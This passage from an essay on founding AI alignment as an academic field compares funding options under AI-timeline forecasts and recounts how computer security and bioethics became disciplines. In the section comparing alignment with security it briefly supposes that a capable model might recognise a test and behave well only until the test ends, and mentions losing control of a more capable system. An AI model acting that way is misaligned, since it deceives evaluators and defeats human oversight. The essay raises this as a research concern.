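| Grant to an established professor | 1 | 3.95 | 18.6 |
| Textbook | 5 | 1.75 | 15.0 |
| New professorship, first graduate | 7 | 1.35 | 13.4 |
| First student trained by that graduate | 15 | 0.5 | 9.0 |

The delays are also guesses, but we can check them against the histories of older fields. The five-year delay for the textbook comes from Ord's estimate for a book. The last row assumes that the first graduate spends two years in temporary research jobs, then becomes a professor and immediately takes on a student.

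To match the programme for the same money, each useful year of the professorship must be worth at least 1.4 times as much as a useful year of the programme under the broad distribution, and at least 3.3 times as much under the early distribution. These ratios are the programme's useful years divided by the professorship's.

A factor of 1.4 doesn't seem hard to reach, because the field already has far more junior recruits than people who can supervise them. One more cohort probably adds less than the last one did, while a professor adds to the supply of supervisors. A factor of 3.3 is much less certain. Nobody has measured *v* for either project, and a permanent post is expensive because the university must pay a salary for decades.

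The formula understates the value of the professorship by counting only the graduates, since a professor does research from the first year and doctoral students publish long before they finish. But it also overstates that value by assuming that a year of work in 2060 is worth as much as a year of work in 2028.

Arrival dates near the median contribute little to the professorship's expected value. Under the broad distribution, about 90% of that value comes from the cases where AI takes 25 or 50 years. Under the early distribution, two-thirds comes from a single case with a 5% probability. If someone distrusts such distant benefits and ignores everything after year 25, the hurdle under the broad distribution would rise from 1.4 to 1.7.

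A grant to an established professor loses little of its value under either distribution. It is also the quickest way to get university researchers working on alignment, but it doesn't create a permanent post that would remain after the money runs out.

### How fast professors can multiply

Compounding is the main attraction of a discipline over a series of fellowships. How fast it works depends on three numbers: the new doctoral students each professor enrols a year (*g*), the share of them who become professors of the same subject (*p*), and the years between enrolling and taking up a post (*L*). If nobody retires, the number of professors eventually grows at a rate *r* that satisfies

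*r* × e^(*Lr*) = *g* × *p*

and doubles every 0.69/*r* years. The exponential term is there because this year's new professors enrolled *L* years ago, when there were fewer professors to teach them. With the figures used earlier, including a lag of eight years, *r* comes to about 6% a year, which is why the number of professors doubled about every eleven years.

Retirement slows this a little. If professors enrol students at a steady rate for 35 years and then retire, the equation becomes

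*g* × *p* × e^(−*Lr*) × (1 − e^(−35*r*)) / *r* = 1

and, keeping the eight-year lag, gives these illustrative results:

| New students per professor each year | Share who become alignment professors | Successors per career | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.9 | None, the field shrinks |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.75 | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.5 | 12.6 years |
| 1 | 20% | 7 | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 50% | 17.5 | 4.6 years |

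The share of students who become professors depends less on how good they are than on how many posts exist. In a discipline with a fixed number of posts, each professor has one successor on average, so if each trains 17 or 18 students in a career, about 6% of those students will become professors. For the share to reach 20%, universities have to keep creating posts, appointing three or four professors for each one who retires. Extra scholarships alone would produce more graduates competing for the same jobs.

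Graduates who leave academia can still do useful alignment work, and most of a professor's early effect would probably come through them. But a professorship funded in 2027 and filled in 2028 would produce only three graduates by Ord's median date, in about 2034, 2036 and 2038. MATS took 120 fellows in a single summer. A doctorate is much deeper training than a ten-week fellowship, but it would have to be worth far more to make up for the difference in numbers.

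Growth from professors training their successors would barely have begun to compound by 2040, since the first graduate's own first student might not finish until 2042. If the number of alignment professors is to grow substantially before 2040, most of the new ones will have to come from other subjects, as the economists Bergemann and Morris did with money from the Alignment Project. Recruiting from other subjects can expand the field before a new generation is trained, but it can't keep the field growing indefinitely without one.

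### The case for discounting slow plans

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still prefer fast projects. According to the November forecasts, AI will probably have automated AI research before a professor hired in 2028 has a student halfway through a PhD. Plans that need more than a few years would then be valuable mostly because the forecasts might be wrong.

Early arrival may also deserve more weight than its probability alone would justify. Society would be less prepared, so the danger would probably be greater and good work might make more difference. People can also aim their work better at the near future, since they know which companies lead and how current models behave. Work aimed at an early arrival often stays useful if AI comes late. For example, someone who learns to test models for deception in 2027 could still use much of that skill in 2037. Slower training lacks this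 advantage, because a student who graduates in 2034 can't help with a crisis in 2029.

Ord agrees with hedging towards early arrival, and in the Forethought essay he urges governments, civil society and academics to do more of it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk have hedged strongly, and may have gone past hedging into betting on early dates. He says he can't be sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they are all working on. His suspicion looks reasonable, since the field trains people mostly through short programmes.

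A more serious objection to slow plans is that alignment is neglected today. If few people work on it now and many will later, an extra person adds more now. Ord concedes that this can outweigh the risk of a slow project arriving too late. In the worked example, suppose that each year of work before 2032 is worth three times as much as a later year. The professorship's first graduate appears after that, so only the short programme gets the bonus. The hurdle rises from 1.4 to about 2 under the broad distribution, and from 3.3 to more than 7 under the early one.

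The right size for that bonus is unclear. The field has grown quickly, so some types of work have become less neglected, but permanent university posts in alignment are still very scarce. The first few posts might deserve a separate bonus because they would make it easier for other departments to create similar ones.

Nearsightedness also counts against slow plans. A department founded in 2027 would hire people who are good at the problems of 2027, and tenure would keep them there for decades. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and he took this as a reason to favour projects that don't depend on the details of today's world. A professorship could meet that test, but only if it were defined broadly rather than tied to a single current technique.

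One response is to divide the work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the kind of automated AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues describe a slightly less than even chance of arriving in 2027. He rejects any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that would fail and leave no fallback if events take longer. No single project is likely to pass both tests, but a field can run fast and slow projects side by side. These projects also compete less than they seem to when they need different people and money. A senior computer scientist who could persuade her university to create a post may not be especially good at running a ten-week fellowship, and a donor who wants to endow a chair may not want to fund a fellowship.

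### Which assumption decides the matter

For a professorship, the number that matters most is the chance that transformative AI will take decades. A stripped-down version of the example makes this clear. Suppose AI arrives either in 2 years or in 25, with nothing in between:

| Chance that AI takes 25 years | Hurdle for the professorship |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 9.6 |

Cutting the chance of a late arrival from 50% to 10% raises the hurdle by only about half, but cutting it further to 1% more than quadruples the hurdle. So someone who thinks AI will very probably arrive within a few years can still have good reason to fund a few professorships, unless they are nearly certain. The case is harder to make because the problem is neglected today, which makes early work more valuable. If work done before 2032 were worth three times as much, the middle figure would rise from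 2.1 to about 4.

At the end of 2026, few of the published forecasts justify near-certainty. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody slows AI development much, yet they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments reached such an agreement and kept to it, the delay could give a professorship enough time to prove worthwhile, even if the earliest technical forecasts were right. The formula also excludes everything after transformative AI arrives, which would be too pessimistic if AI systems could finish research that people had started.

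The same reasoning doesn't support building every part of a discipline at once. Grants to established professors are worth making under either distribution. A modest number of broadly defined tenure lines looks worthwhile unless late arrival is very unlikely. Anything that produces results only through a second generation of professors requires much more confidence that there will be time, since it would be useful for an average of half a year under the early distribution and nine years under the broad one.

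## How did computer security become a university discipline?

In 1975 Dorothy Denning completed one of the first doctoral theses on computer security, at Purdue University. Purdue opened the first regular graduate degree in the subject 25 years later, according to *Ph.D.s in Cybersecurity* (2025), a history by CERIAS, the university's security research centre. Computer security is probably alignment's closest precedent. Researchers in both subjects try to stop computer systems from doing harm their owners don't want, and both groups had trouble persuading computer scientists that the work belonged in a university.

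### A military problem

Early computers ran one job at a time, so a locked door could protect the data on them. By the 1960s, time-sharing allowed many people at separate terminals to use one machine at once. Computers were expensive, and the US armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share them. But then only the operating system would prevent users from reading files above their clearance.

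The Defense Department set up a task force on computer security under Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation. Its 1970 report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, concluded that existing technology could not protect secrets on a machine open to people without clearance. In 1972 James Anderson and a panel of specialists finished the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the Air Force. They considered a more dangerous user, who writes programs to attack the system from inside. Patching flaws one by one won't stop such an attacker, who needs only one flaw the defenders missed. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to read or change data. It has to resist tampering, be impossible to bypass, and be small enough for people to verify that it works.

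Anderson's design gave researchers a clear task. Before the military could trust such a component, they had to define "secure" exactly and prove that the software met the definition. The Air Force paid for much of this work, some of it at MITRE, a nonprofit research company. In 1983 the Defense Department published the Orange Book, which set out criteria for grading commercial systems by how far buyers could trust them with secrets.

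### Theory before jobs

Denning's thesis was about information flow. In her model, each piece of data has a security class, and a program must not let information pass from a higher class to a lower one. Banning copying isn't enough, because a program can reveal a secret binary digit without copying it, by writing a 1 to a public file if the digit is 1 and a 0 otherwise.

Also in 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information. Under least privilege, for example, a program gets only the access its task requires. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. The principles lasted because they didn't depend on the details of any machine. About 25 years later, Bishop wrote in *Academia and Education in Information Security* that they still applied to every security mechanism.

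Bishop also valued a 1976 proof by Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman that no single algorithm can tell, for every possible system, whether it is secure in a precisely defined sense. The proof saved other researchers from looking for such an algorithm. Later work described more restricted systems for which an algorithm can answer the question, and Bishop said that almost all real systems are of this kind.

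The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, held its first Symposium on Security and Privacy in 1980. Denning began teaching a regular course in 1981 and published a textbook, *Cryptography and Data Security*, in 1982. Even then, seven years after her thesis, the subject offered very few academic careers. Matt Bishop, her teaching assistant, finished his doctorate under her in 1984, nine years after hers, so the seven years assumed earlier for a new alignment professor's first graduate may be slightly optimistic.

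Eugene Spafford, who later did more than anyone to build the subject at Purdue, was a graduate student at Georgia Tech in the early 1980s. In *An Interview with Eugene H. Spafford* (Yost, 2013), he recalled everyone telling him that security wasn't an academic career unless he worked on cryptography or on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification. Computer scientists knew that testing could never find every flaw, and the Cold War made any flaw look dangerous, so funding went to researchers who promised proofs. Purdue hired Spafford in 1987 to work on software engineering and distributed systems.

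Reviewers for the early symposium also favored theory. In the early 1990s Spafford and a student, Gene Kim, wrote Tripwire, a program that records a fingerprint of each file on a computer and raises an alarm if a file changes. Thousands of sites came to use it. When Spafford submitted a paper about Tripwire to the symposium, the reviewers asked why he was submitting work on a program he had already built and that worked.

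Military money also narrowed the subject. The armed forces cared mostly about keeping secrets, while a bank or a hospital also needs its records to be correct and available. In *One View of A Critical National Need*, Spafford joked that Cold War doctrine allowed one to blow up the computers, shoot the users and burn down the building, as long as the enemy didn't get the data. Journals and conferences formed around the military's problems and were slow to accept work on others. Dependence on one dominant customer can easily narrow a field this way, and alignment may face a similar risk because it depends on a few funders.

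### The worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, copied itself across the internet and overloaded thousands of computers. Spafford, who had been at Purdue for about a year, took the code apart and wrote a technical report on how it worked. Purdue mailed more than 1,900 copies in six months.

Spafford had worked on practical security for years, but colleagues saw it as a hobby or a support job. After the worm, a trade association asked him to write a book on computer viruses, and companies that had ignored his research on software testing wanted to hear from him about security. Carnegie Mellon formed a centre to coordinate responses to attacks. In 1992 Spafford started a security laboratory at Purdue called COAST.

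The first large grant to Spafford's group came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and lasted a year. According to Spafford, DARPA wanted him to say he would try to detect all intrusions on a protected system. He refused because he thought this was impossible, since a computer's records show what someone did but not why. DARPA withdrew the money, leaving him unable to pay his students. Sun, Microsoft and several telecommunications companies then provided funding.

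COAST's first doctoral student graduated in 1995, only three years after the laboratory opened. Spafford already had a post, so he could supervise a security thesis without waiting for a new one. This supports the earlier conclusion that grants to established professors are the quickest way to start university research.

### Building the field on purpose

On 11 February 1997 (CERIAS, *House Subcommittee Videotape*, 1997), Spafford told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the country was training almost nobody to do security research. By his count, the four universities with recognised security centres had awarded 16 doctorates in the subject over five years, while universities in the United States and Canada had awarded about 5,500 in computer science and engineering as a whole. Only three of the 16 had gone into academic careers.

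Part of the reason was that companies offered COAST's new PhDs almost $100,000 a year, while an assistant professor of computer science earned about $67,900 on a twelve-month basis. Graduates also believed that tenure committees undervalued practical work, and they saw professors spending their time on paperwork because grants didn't cover support staff.

Spafford asked for scholarships or forgivable loans for graduate students, and for awards to new PhDs on condition that they took a tenure-track job and stayed for a minimum number of years. He also wanted long-term money for staff and equipment at the existing centres, support for new programmes elsewhere, and more help from industry. He estimated the combined cost at $20 million to $25 million a year for a decade.

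Frickel and Gross's theory predicts that a new field does better when high-status scholars complain. Spafford was still an associate professor, but U.S. Congress' *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997) records that the chair introduced him as the founder of the world's largest academic group in information security. He also framed the problem well for members of Congress, as a threat to national security and a shortage of trained people, both of which they knew how to address.

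The government responded to the shortage in two main ways. In 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government communications, named seven universities as Centers of Academic Excellence. The designation came with no money, and Bishop called it only a first step, though a university could use it to attract students and impress its own administrators. The National Science Foundation (NSF) then started the Scholarship for Service, which pays for students' degrees if they agree to work for the government afterwards. Its first 31 students enrolled in 2001.

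CERIAS says that Spafford's testimony inspired both programmes. But NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) traces the scholarship to a presidential directive of May 1998. A presidential commission had already made its own recommendations on protecting critical infrastructure, which the House discussed at another 1997 hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 1997). Spafford probably helped an effort that was already under way.

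Purdue's provost offered to create a security centre for Spafford because the university was afraid of losing him to Georgia Tech, which had discussed hiring him to run one. The centre, CERIAS, opened in May 1998 and could recruit from any department, which mattered because some of Spafford's computer science colleagues disliked his interest in ethics and policy. The Lilly Endowment, an Indiana foundation, gave it about $4.5 million.

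Spafford spent much of the grant on small awards to professors in other subjects who were willing to try a security project. Some changed the direction of their careers, and others, he said, "took the money and ran." Route Fifty's *Purdue forges top cyber research center* reports that the grant paid for about 80 projects, four faculty hires and a dozen graduate students. The money ran out within four years, and the centre went back to relying on sponsors, who largely decided what it studied. But two of the staff Spafford hired with the grant later became full professors at Purdue, in education and digital forensics. CERIAS now has more than 150 affiliated faculty in 20 departments.

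Purdue University's *History of Information Security at Purdue* dates the university's interdisciplinary master's degree to 2000 and the matching doctorate to 2003, though Route Fifty gives 2002 and 2008. Most of Purdue's security researchers still earned their doctorates in older subjects such as computer science, so a field can produce many specialists before it has its own degree.

Standard curricula took longer. Professional bodies were certifying security staff in the 1990s, and the federal government had its own training standards. *Background to the Development of a Curriculum for the History of “Cyber* (Caelli, Liu and Longley, 2013) describes how the two main computing societies added security as a separate area in their 2013 model curriculum for computer science. A joint task force published a model curriculum for whole degrees in cybersecurity in 2017. The following year ABET,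 which accredits American computing and engineering degrees, accredited the first programmes under its new cybersecurity criteria. By 2020, about 45 years after Denning's thesis, it also required every computing degree it accredited to cover secure computing.

### How many researchers it produced

CERIAS gives these estimates for American universities:

| Period | Security doctorates a year |
|---|---|
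| 1988–1998 | 5–10 |
| 1999–2010 | 30–50 |
| 2011 onwards | 100–150 or more |

The figures come from Rob Morton, one of Spafford's doctoral students, who compiled them partly with Google's Gemini Deep Search, an AI search tool. CERIAS corrected Purdue's figures from local records but doesn't describe a similar check for other universities. The figures also use a broad definition that includes theses on privacy and cryptography.

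Counts from the time were lower. CERIAS says that Spafford's 1997 testimony put national production at two or three security doctorates a year. His written testimony gave an average of three a year at the four centres and acknowledged that other universities produced some graduates too. In 2001, *Statement of Eugene H. Spafford* reported that 23 universities, including some of the largest programmes, had awarded 20 security doctorates in three years. That is fewer than seven a year, whereas Morton's estimates suggest at least 30. A narrower definition and the universities missing from the survey might explain part of the gap. The figure of 30 is also an average over 1999 to 2010, when output was growing, so output in 2001 was probably well below 30.

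Annual output still clearly rose. Using the midpoints of the first and last ranges, it grew about seventeenfold between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, doubling roughly every six years. The number of alignment professors in the earlier illustrative calculation took about twice as long to double. Security probably grew faster because people already working in other subjects moved into it, as they did at Purdue, and the government kept paying for students.

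Even with this help, it took about 14 years from Spafford's testimony for output to exceed 100 a year. Spafford thought only "a few score" academics in the country did any security research or specialised teaching in 1997. Alignment's university groups may be about as small today. If alignment began a similar effort in 2027 and grew at the same speed, its output would exceed 100 a year around 2041, three years after Ord's median date for transformative AI.

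Growth was also uneven, and the field needed repeated lobbying even with a military customer and a decade of attacks on the internet. In 2001 a small federal grant programme for protecting critical infrastructure received 133 proposals and could fund only nine, and the Senate then removed its money for the following year. William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, told the same House committee that the country's research base in security was tiny, as Computerworld's *Security experts* reported. In 2002 Congress passed a law authorising more research and education, according to testimony by the NSF's director, Colwell (2003).

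### A supply of government staff

The Scholarship for Service had produced 5,341 graduates by October 2025, and NSF says 95.3% found qualifying jobs. The NSA alone hired 846 of them. In surveys, 72% of supervisors rated these graduates above comparable employees from elsewhere. That is only the opinion of people who chose to hire them, but the government does seem to have got the skilled staff it wanted.

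The programme trained few researchers. From 2018 to 2025, about 55% of its graduates took master's degrees, 40% took bachelor's degrees and 3.5% took doctorates. At least 70% must join the federal executive branch, and no more than 10% may work off their obligation by teaching at participating institutions. Spafford pointed out in 2001 that the scholarship did nothing about the critical shortage of PhDs. By 2025 the programme's budget was about $72 million, roughly three times the annual sum he had requested for his whole plan in 1997, without adjusting for inflation.

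Bishop complained in 2000 that the government's plan used "education" mainly to mean training, which teaches people how to configure a particular system, whereas doctoral students learn to find the principles behind a whole class of systems. He wanted both training and doctoral education, but he feared a field full of specialists in which nobody could ask whether there was another approach.

A discipline that depends on one employer is also vulnerable when that employer stops hiring. From February 2025, federal agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled job offers to scholarship students, according to Defense One (2025). Graduates have 18 months to start a qualifying job before the scholarship becomes a debt. CyberScoop reported that some could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars. NSF paused enrolment of new scholars that autumn and resumed it in January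 2026.

The government then gave graduates more time to meet their job obligations. MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown* quotes the federal personnel office as saying it had not yet moved anyone into repayment. But CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reports that the main civilian cybersecurity agency cancelled its summer internships in spring 2026, after telling students in February that it expected to offer 100. The personnel office said it was confident of placing nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. NSF's placement rate covers everyone since 2001, so it is weak evidence of how recent graduates have fared.

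CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has advised the government to make hiring more predictable. That would help, though no scholarship programme can guarantee jobs in agencies that a later administration shrinks. In 2025, a tenured security professor was much better protected than a student who had promised to work for the government.

### Whether systems became safer

The people who built the field were among the first to say that its knowledge wasn't being used. In 1988, Morris's worm exploited a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold and overwrites neighbouring memory, sometimes in a way that lets an attacker run commands. Spafford complained in 1997 that companies were still releasing software with the same kind of flaw, and Bishop made the same complaint in 2000.

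Bishop also compared two attacks by email. In the late 1980s, a message on IBM's networks invited people to run a program that drew a Christmas tree. The program also sent itself to everyone in their address files. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread in almost the same way. These examples show that publishing a lesson isn't enough to make companies apply it. They don't prove that the discipline failed once it had grown, because universities had trained few specialists by 2000.

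Companies had reasons to ignore the research. Spafford told Congress in 2001 that a firm that spent extra time on security would fall behind its competitors, and that software licences usually protected it from liability for damage. Customers didn't always want security either. *The State of INFOSEC Education in Academia* (Bishop, 1997) describes a vendor that changed its system to distrust other computers by default. Small businesses found that their machines could no longer communicate with one another, didn't know how to fix this, and complained until the vendor reversed the change.

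Government purchasing didn't solve the problem. The Orange Book led to some very secure systems, but Caelli and colleagues list several that failed in the market. They also list a failed federal effort to make agencies buy to a minimum standard by 1992. Spafford thought the evaluations were too cumbersome and too focused on secrecy for commercial buyers. Caelli and colleagues say the large industry selling add-on security products arguably exists because the makers of ordinary computers and software didn't build in enough protection.

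Still, university research has made some attacks harder. In 1998 a group at the Oregon Graduate Institute published StackGuard, which places a known value in memory next to the address an attacker wants to overwrite. If the value has changed, the program stops before the attacker can take control. Similar checks are now standard in widely used compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs. Academics at Stanford and MIT did much of the early public work on the cryptography that protects web traffic. According to Spafford, a workshop at Purdue also helped turn a MITRE project into CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

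Compiler checks and web encryption spread widely partly because vendors could add them without asking much of their customers. Customers who bought Orange Book systems had to pay more and accept less convenience. Customers might also resist an alignment method that makes a model slower or less useful, however good the research behind it.

Nobody can say how much worse computer security would be without the university discipline. Counts of break-ins can't show this, because the number of computers, the value of what they hold and the number of attackers have all grown enormously. The discipline probably produced useful defences and many skilled people, but had limited power over the companies whose products needed protecting. Its effect on the workforce is much better documented than its effect on security.

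### Whether security is a science

Researchers also disagree about how much the field knows. In 2010 the Defense Department asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, whether security could have a scientific basis. In *Science of Cyber-Security*, the group observed that people build the environment that security researchers study, so it has few fixed laws like those of physics. Attackers also change their methods once they learn how a defence works. JASON still thought a science was possible if researchers borrowed from several fields, including medicine and economics. The group wanted a common vocabulary, better reporting of experiments and university centres for long-term research. The NSA later funded several small university groups to work on the science of security.

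Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research and Paul van Oorschot of Carleton University were unimpressed by the progress. In *SoK: Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), they argued that security researchers often confuse what they have proved with what they have observed. A proof can establish with certainty that a mathematical model is secure, but only observation can show whether a real system behaves like the model.

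Bishop had given an example of this mistake in 2000. He and other researchers had examined a method for detecting malicious equipment on a network. The method assumed that every packet of data entering the network could be accounted for. The theory was excellent, but real networks lose packets even when no one is attacking them, and once the method allowed for this, an attacker could disguise an attack as ordinary packet loss.

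Herley and van Oorschot also objected to claims that nobody can refute. Suppose an expert says that a company isn't secure unless its staff change their passwords every 90 days. If the company ignores this advice and suffers a break-in, the expert seems to be right. If nothing happens, the expert can say that an attack may still come. Security advice piles up because no observation gives anyone a reason to drop it.

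In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym replied to five common complaints about the field, including that security has no laws of nature and that researchers can't run proper experiments. In their view, these complaints rest on an old picture of science that most philosophers have abandoned. Astronomers, for example, can't run experiments on stars, but they can use careful observations to choose between explanations. Spring, Moore and Pym concluded that security researchers already practise a science, and that the useful question is why its results are often unsatisfactory.

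Their defence of the label is convincing, but security still has the problem of advice that nobody can refute. A field can deserve to be called a science and still have weak evidence for much of what it recommends. Universities created posts without waiting for the dispute to end, and Purdue's degree was already ten years old when JASON reported. This fits Kuhn's exception for subjects that exist to meet a social need.

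### How alignment compares

Alignment researchers may also face an adversary. A capable model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over, just as an attacker avoids the defences he knows about. The asymmetry that troubled Herley and van Oorschot applies here too, because tests can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Some older security ideas carry over directly. Least privilege, for instance, is a sensible rule for deciding which files and accounts an AI agent should be able to use.

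Both fields also depend on private companies' systems. Spafford complained in 2001 that companies and agencies wouldn't share records of real attacks, so researchers couldn't test their theories properly. Some faculty had also faced legal threats for publishing what they found. Alignment researchers need access to the most capable models, and the companies that own them decide how much access to give. These companies also compete with universities for staff, as security companies did in 1997.

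One advantage computer security had, and alignment lacks, was a government that wanted to buy the results. The US military was funding research and setting security requirements for products before most universities taught the subject, and its agencies later hired thousands of graduates. Governments have begun to pay for alignment research, but mostly through grants, and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are young and small compared with the American defence establishment.

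Computer security's other advantage was a steady supply of visible failures that civilisation could survive. The 1988 worm did more for Spafford's career than any theory did, and every large attack since has given researchers evidence and a reason to ask for funding. Present AI systems also fail in ways that people can study, but the failure that most worries alignment researchers, losing control of a system more capable than people, might not happen first on a small scale. If it doesn't, advocates of alignment will have to win professorships without an equivalent of the worm, or rely on lesser failures to make their case.

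Alignment may be able to use some of the institutions that security built. NSF has renamed its scholarship programme CyberAICorps to cover both AI and cybersecurity, and announced the first awards under that name on 28 July 2026. Under its old name, the programme had already paid researchers at three universities to develop six courses on AI and security, including one on AI alignment. A security department has tenure lines, students and experience with adversaries, so it could take in alignment researchers much sooner than a new department could open. The risk is that it would hire people to protect AI systems from outside attackers, work its sponsors are used to funding, and leave the study of the systems' own goals to others.

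## How did bioethics become a discipline, and what did it change?

Bioethics is the study of ethical questions in medicine and biology, such as when a doctor may switch off a ventilator. Its first research centre opened in 1969, and within about twenty years most American hospitals had an ethics committee. Computer security took about 45 years to go from Denning's thesis to a place in every accredited American computing degree. Bioethics probably moved faster because hospitals and universities mainly wanted rules to follow, and a commission can write rules without first solving a technical problem.

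### When doctors decided alone

For most of the twentieth century, American doctors treated medical ethics as a matter for doctors alone. The American Medical Association (AMA) had adopted a code of ethics in 1847, modelled on an English book by Thomas Percival. In 1927 the pharmacologist Chauncey Leake complained that Percival had really written about etiquette, not ethics, and called on philosophers to examine medicine properly. According to the National Academies' *Systematic Approaches To Bioethics*, nobody took up the call until 1953, when the theologian Joseph Fletcher published a book on questions such as euthanasia and whether doctors should tell patients the truth.

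New machines then raised problems that the old code didn't cover. From 1960, a tube called the Scribner shunt let people with failed kidneys live on dialysis for years, but hospitals had far too few machines, so someone had to choose who would live. Ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, which made it unclear when a patient was dead. Some doctors wanted outside help, and in 1957 an international congress of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII when they should stop trying to resuscitate a patient (Stevens, 2014, *The History of Bioethics*).

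There were also scandals. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described 22 unethical experiments on human subjects. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers had deliberately infected some of the children with hepatitis. In 1969 the parents of a baby with Down's syndrome refused permission for surgery to clear a blocked intestine. Staff at Johns Hopkins put the baby in a corner of the nursery, where it starved to death over 15 days. Several of the hospital's doctors thought the case was not so unusual. After a film about it caused an outcry, the hospital's directors announced an interdisciplinary board to advise on difficult cases.

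The scandals explain only part of how bioethics became a discipline. The most infamous was the Tuskegee study, which involved 600 poor Black men and left many of them untreated for syphilis. It became widely known only in 1972, after the first two bioethics centres had opened, so it can't explain why people founded them. It probably helps explain why Congress acted two years later.

### Two centres and an essay

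The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded what became the Hastings Center in New York in 1969. They turned down affiliation with a university and at first refused corporate money. Callahan's mother lent them their first funds. By the end of the first year they had grants from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, among others. The centre ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal. By 1977 the centre's annual budget was $1 million.

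The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 with money from the Kennedy family's foundation. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Medical schools had also begun to appoint philosophers and theologians to teach ethics. These teachers published mostly in medical journals, so they had to drop the vocabulary of their old subjects and write for doctors. The first graduate programmes in bioethics appeared in the 1980s, and there were still only about a dozen in the mid-1990s. As in computer security, the first generation of bioethicists came from other subjects.

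Muehlhauser (2017) estimated in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* that early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. If he meant dollars of the time, that would be very roughly $60 million to $120 million today. Alignment has already attracted funding on this scale, as Open Philanthropy's two grants to CHAI, the gift for Binghamton's centre and the Alignment Project's fund add up to about $80 million.

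Muehlhauser wanted lessons for Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk. He concluded that the funders of bioethics had done most of the obvious things, such as paying for centres, workshops and fellowships, and "got lucky" in how much these achieved. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly without these funders, but he relied on a few published histories and admitted that it was hard to know.

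In a short essay, *Bioethics as a Discipline*, Callahan (1973) set out what he wanted the new subject to become. He began by warning that the academic disciplines he had seen were too often arrogant, isolated, neurotic and narrow. He gave bioethicists three tasks: identifying the moral questions in a case, offering a systematic way to think about them, and helping doctors and scientists make the right decision. He considered the last the hardest, because discussion eventually has to end in a decision.

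To do all this, a bioethicist would need to understand the sociology of medicine, the psychology of doctors and patients, the history of their values and the methods of moral philosophy. Callahan admitted that this was an impossible list of demands. He also advised his colleagues to begin with the problems that doctors thought they had, even though the doctors would probably be wrong about the real issues.

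Schütz argues in *Strategic Ambiguity* that Callahan's title was a strategy for winning legitimacy. Doctors and officials knew what a discipline was and would take one seriously. The Library of Congress cited Callahan when it made "bioethics" a subject heading in 1974. Yet Callahan disliked the word, never called himself a bioethicist, and said decades later that bioethics wasn't a discipline.

### How scholarship became compulsory

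In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. The law allowed no more than five of its 11 members to be doctors or scientists. The commission was weaker than the body senators had first proposed in 1968, since it covered only experiments on people, could recommend but not enforce, and would last four years. Even so, the National Academies chapter calls the commission the most important stimulus to academic bioethics. It asked many philosophers and theologians for essays on specific problems, which drew people into the field who would otherwise have stayed with more speculative questions.

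Congress also told the commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. It answered in the Belmont Report of 1978, which named three principles and attached a practical requirement to each:

- *Respect for persons* requires informed consent, so researchers must tell people what an experiment involves and let them refuse.
- *Beneficence* requires researchers to weigh the risks against the expected benefits.
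- *Justice* requires a fair choice of subjects. Researchers shouldn't pick children in an institution because they are easy to recruit.

These principles mattered because the government had a way to apply them. The 1974 law also required institutions that wanted federal money for research on people to set up review boards, and in 1981 the government rewrote its research rules largely as the commission had suggested. From then on, scientists seeking federal grants for such research had to convince a board that the subjects would give informed consent and that the risks were reasonable.

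Hospital ethics committees spread later and even faster. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds found committees in 4.3%. That year a second federal body, the President's Commission, encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model bill that states could copy. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, says that 60% of hospitals had a committee by 1985, but *Clinical Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, dates the rise above 60% to 1987, and *The Status of Hospital Ethics Committees in Pennsylvania* (1998) attributes the 60% figure to a 1989 survey. Aulisio (2016) reports that the share passed 90% by the late 1990s.

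The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced a standard requiring a committee or something equivalent, which Baker dates to 1988. By most of these dates, a majority of hospitals had formed committees before they had to, perhaps because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. In 1982, for example, a court let parents refuse life-saving surgery for another baby with Down's syndrome, and hospitals responded by creating committees to review such cases. The accreditation standard then led slower hospitals to form committees and made it difficult for any hospital to disband one.

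A hospital can meet such a standard and rarely use its committee. Fox, Danis and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 600 American hospitals and estimated that ethics consultants and committees advised on about 68,000 cases a year, 94% more than in 2000. But the median hospital still had only three cases a year. Most of the growth was in large hospitals, and the consultants were no better educated than before.

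Teaching grew as well, though surveys differ in what they counted:

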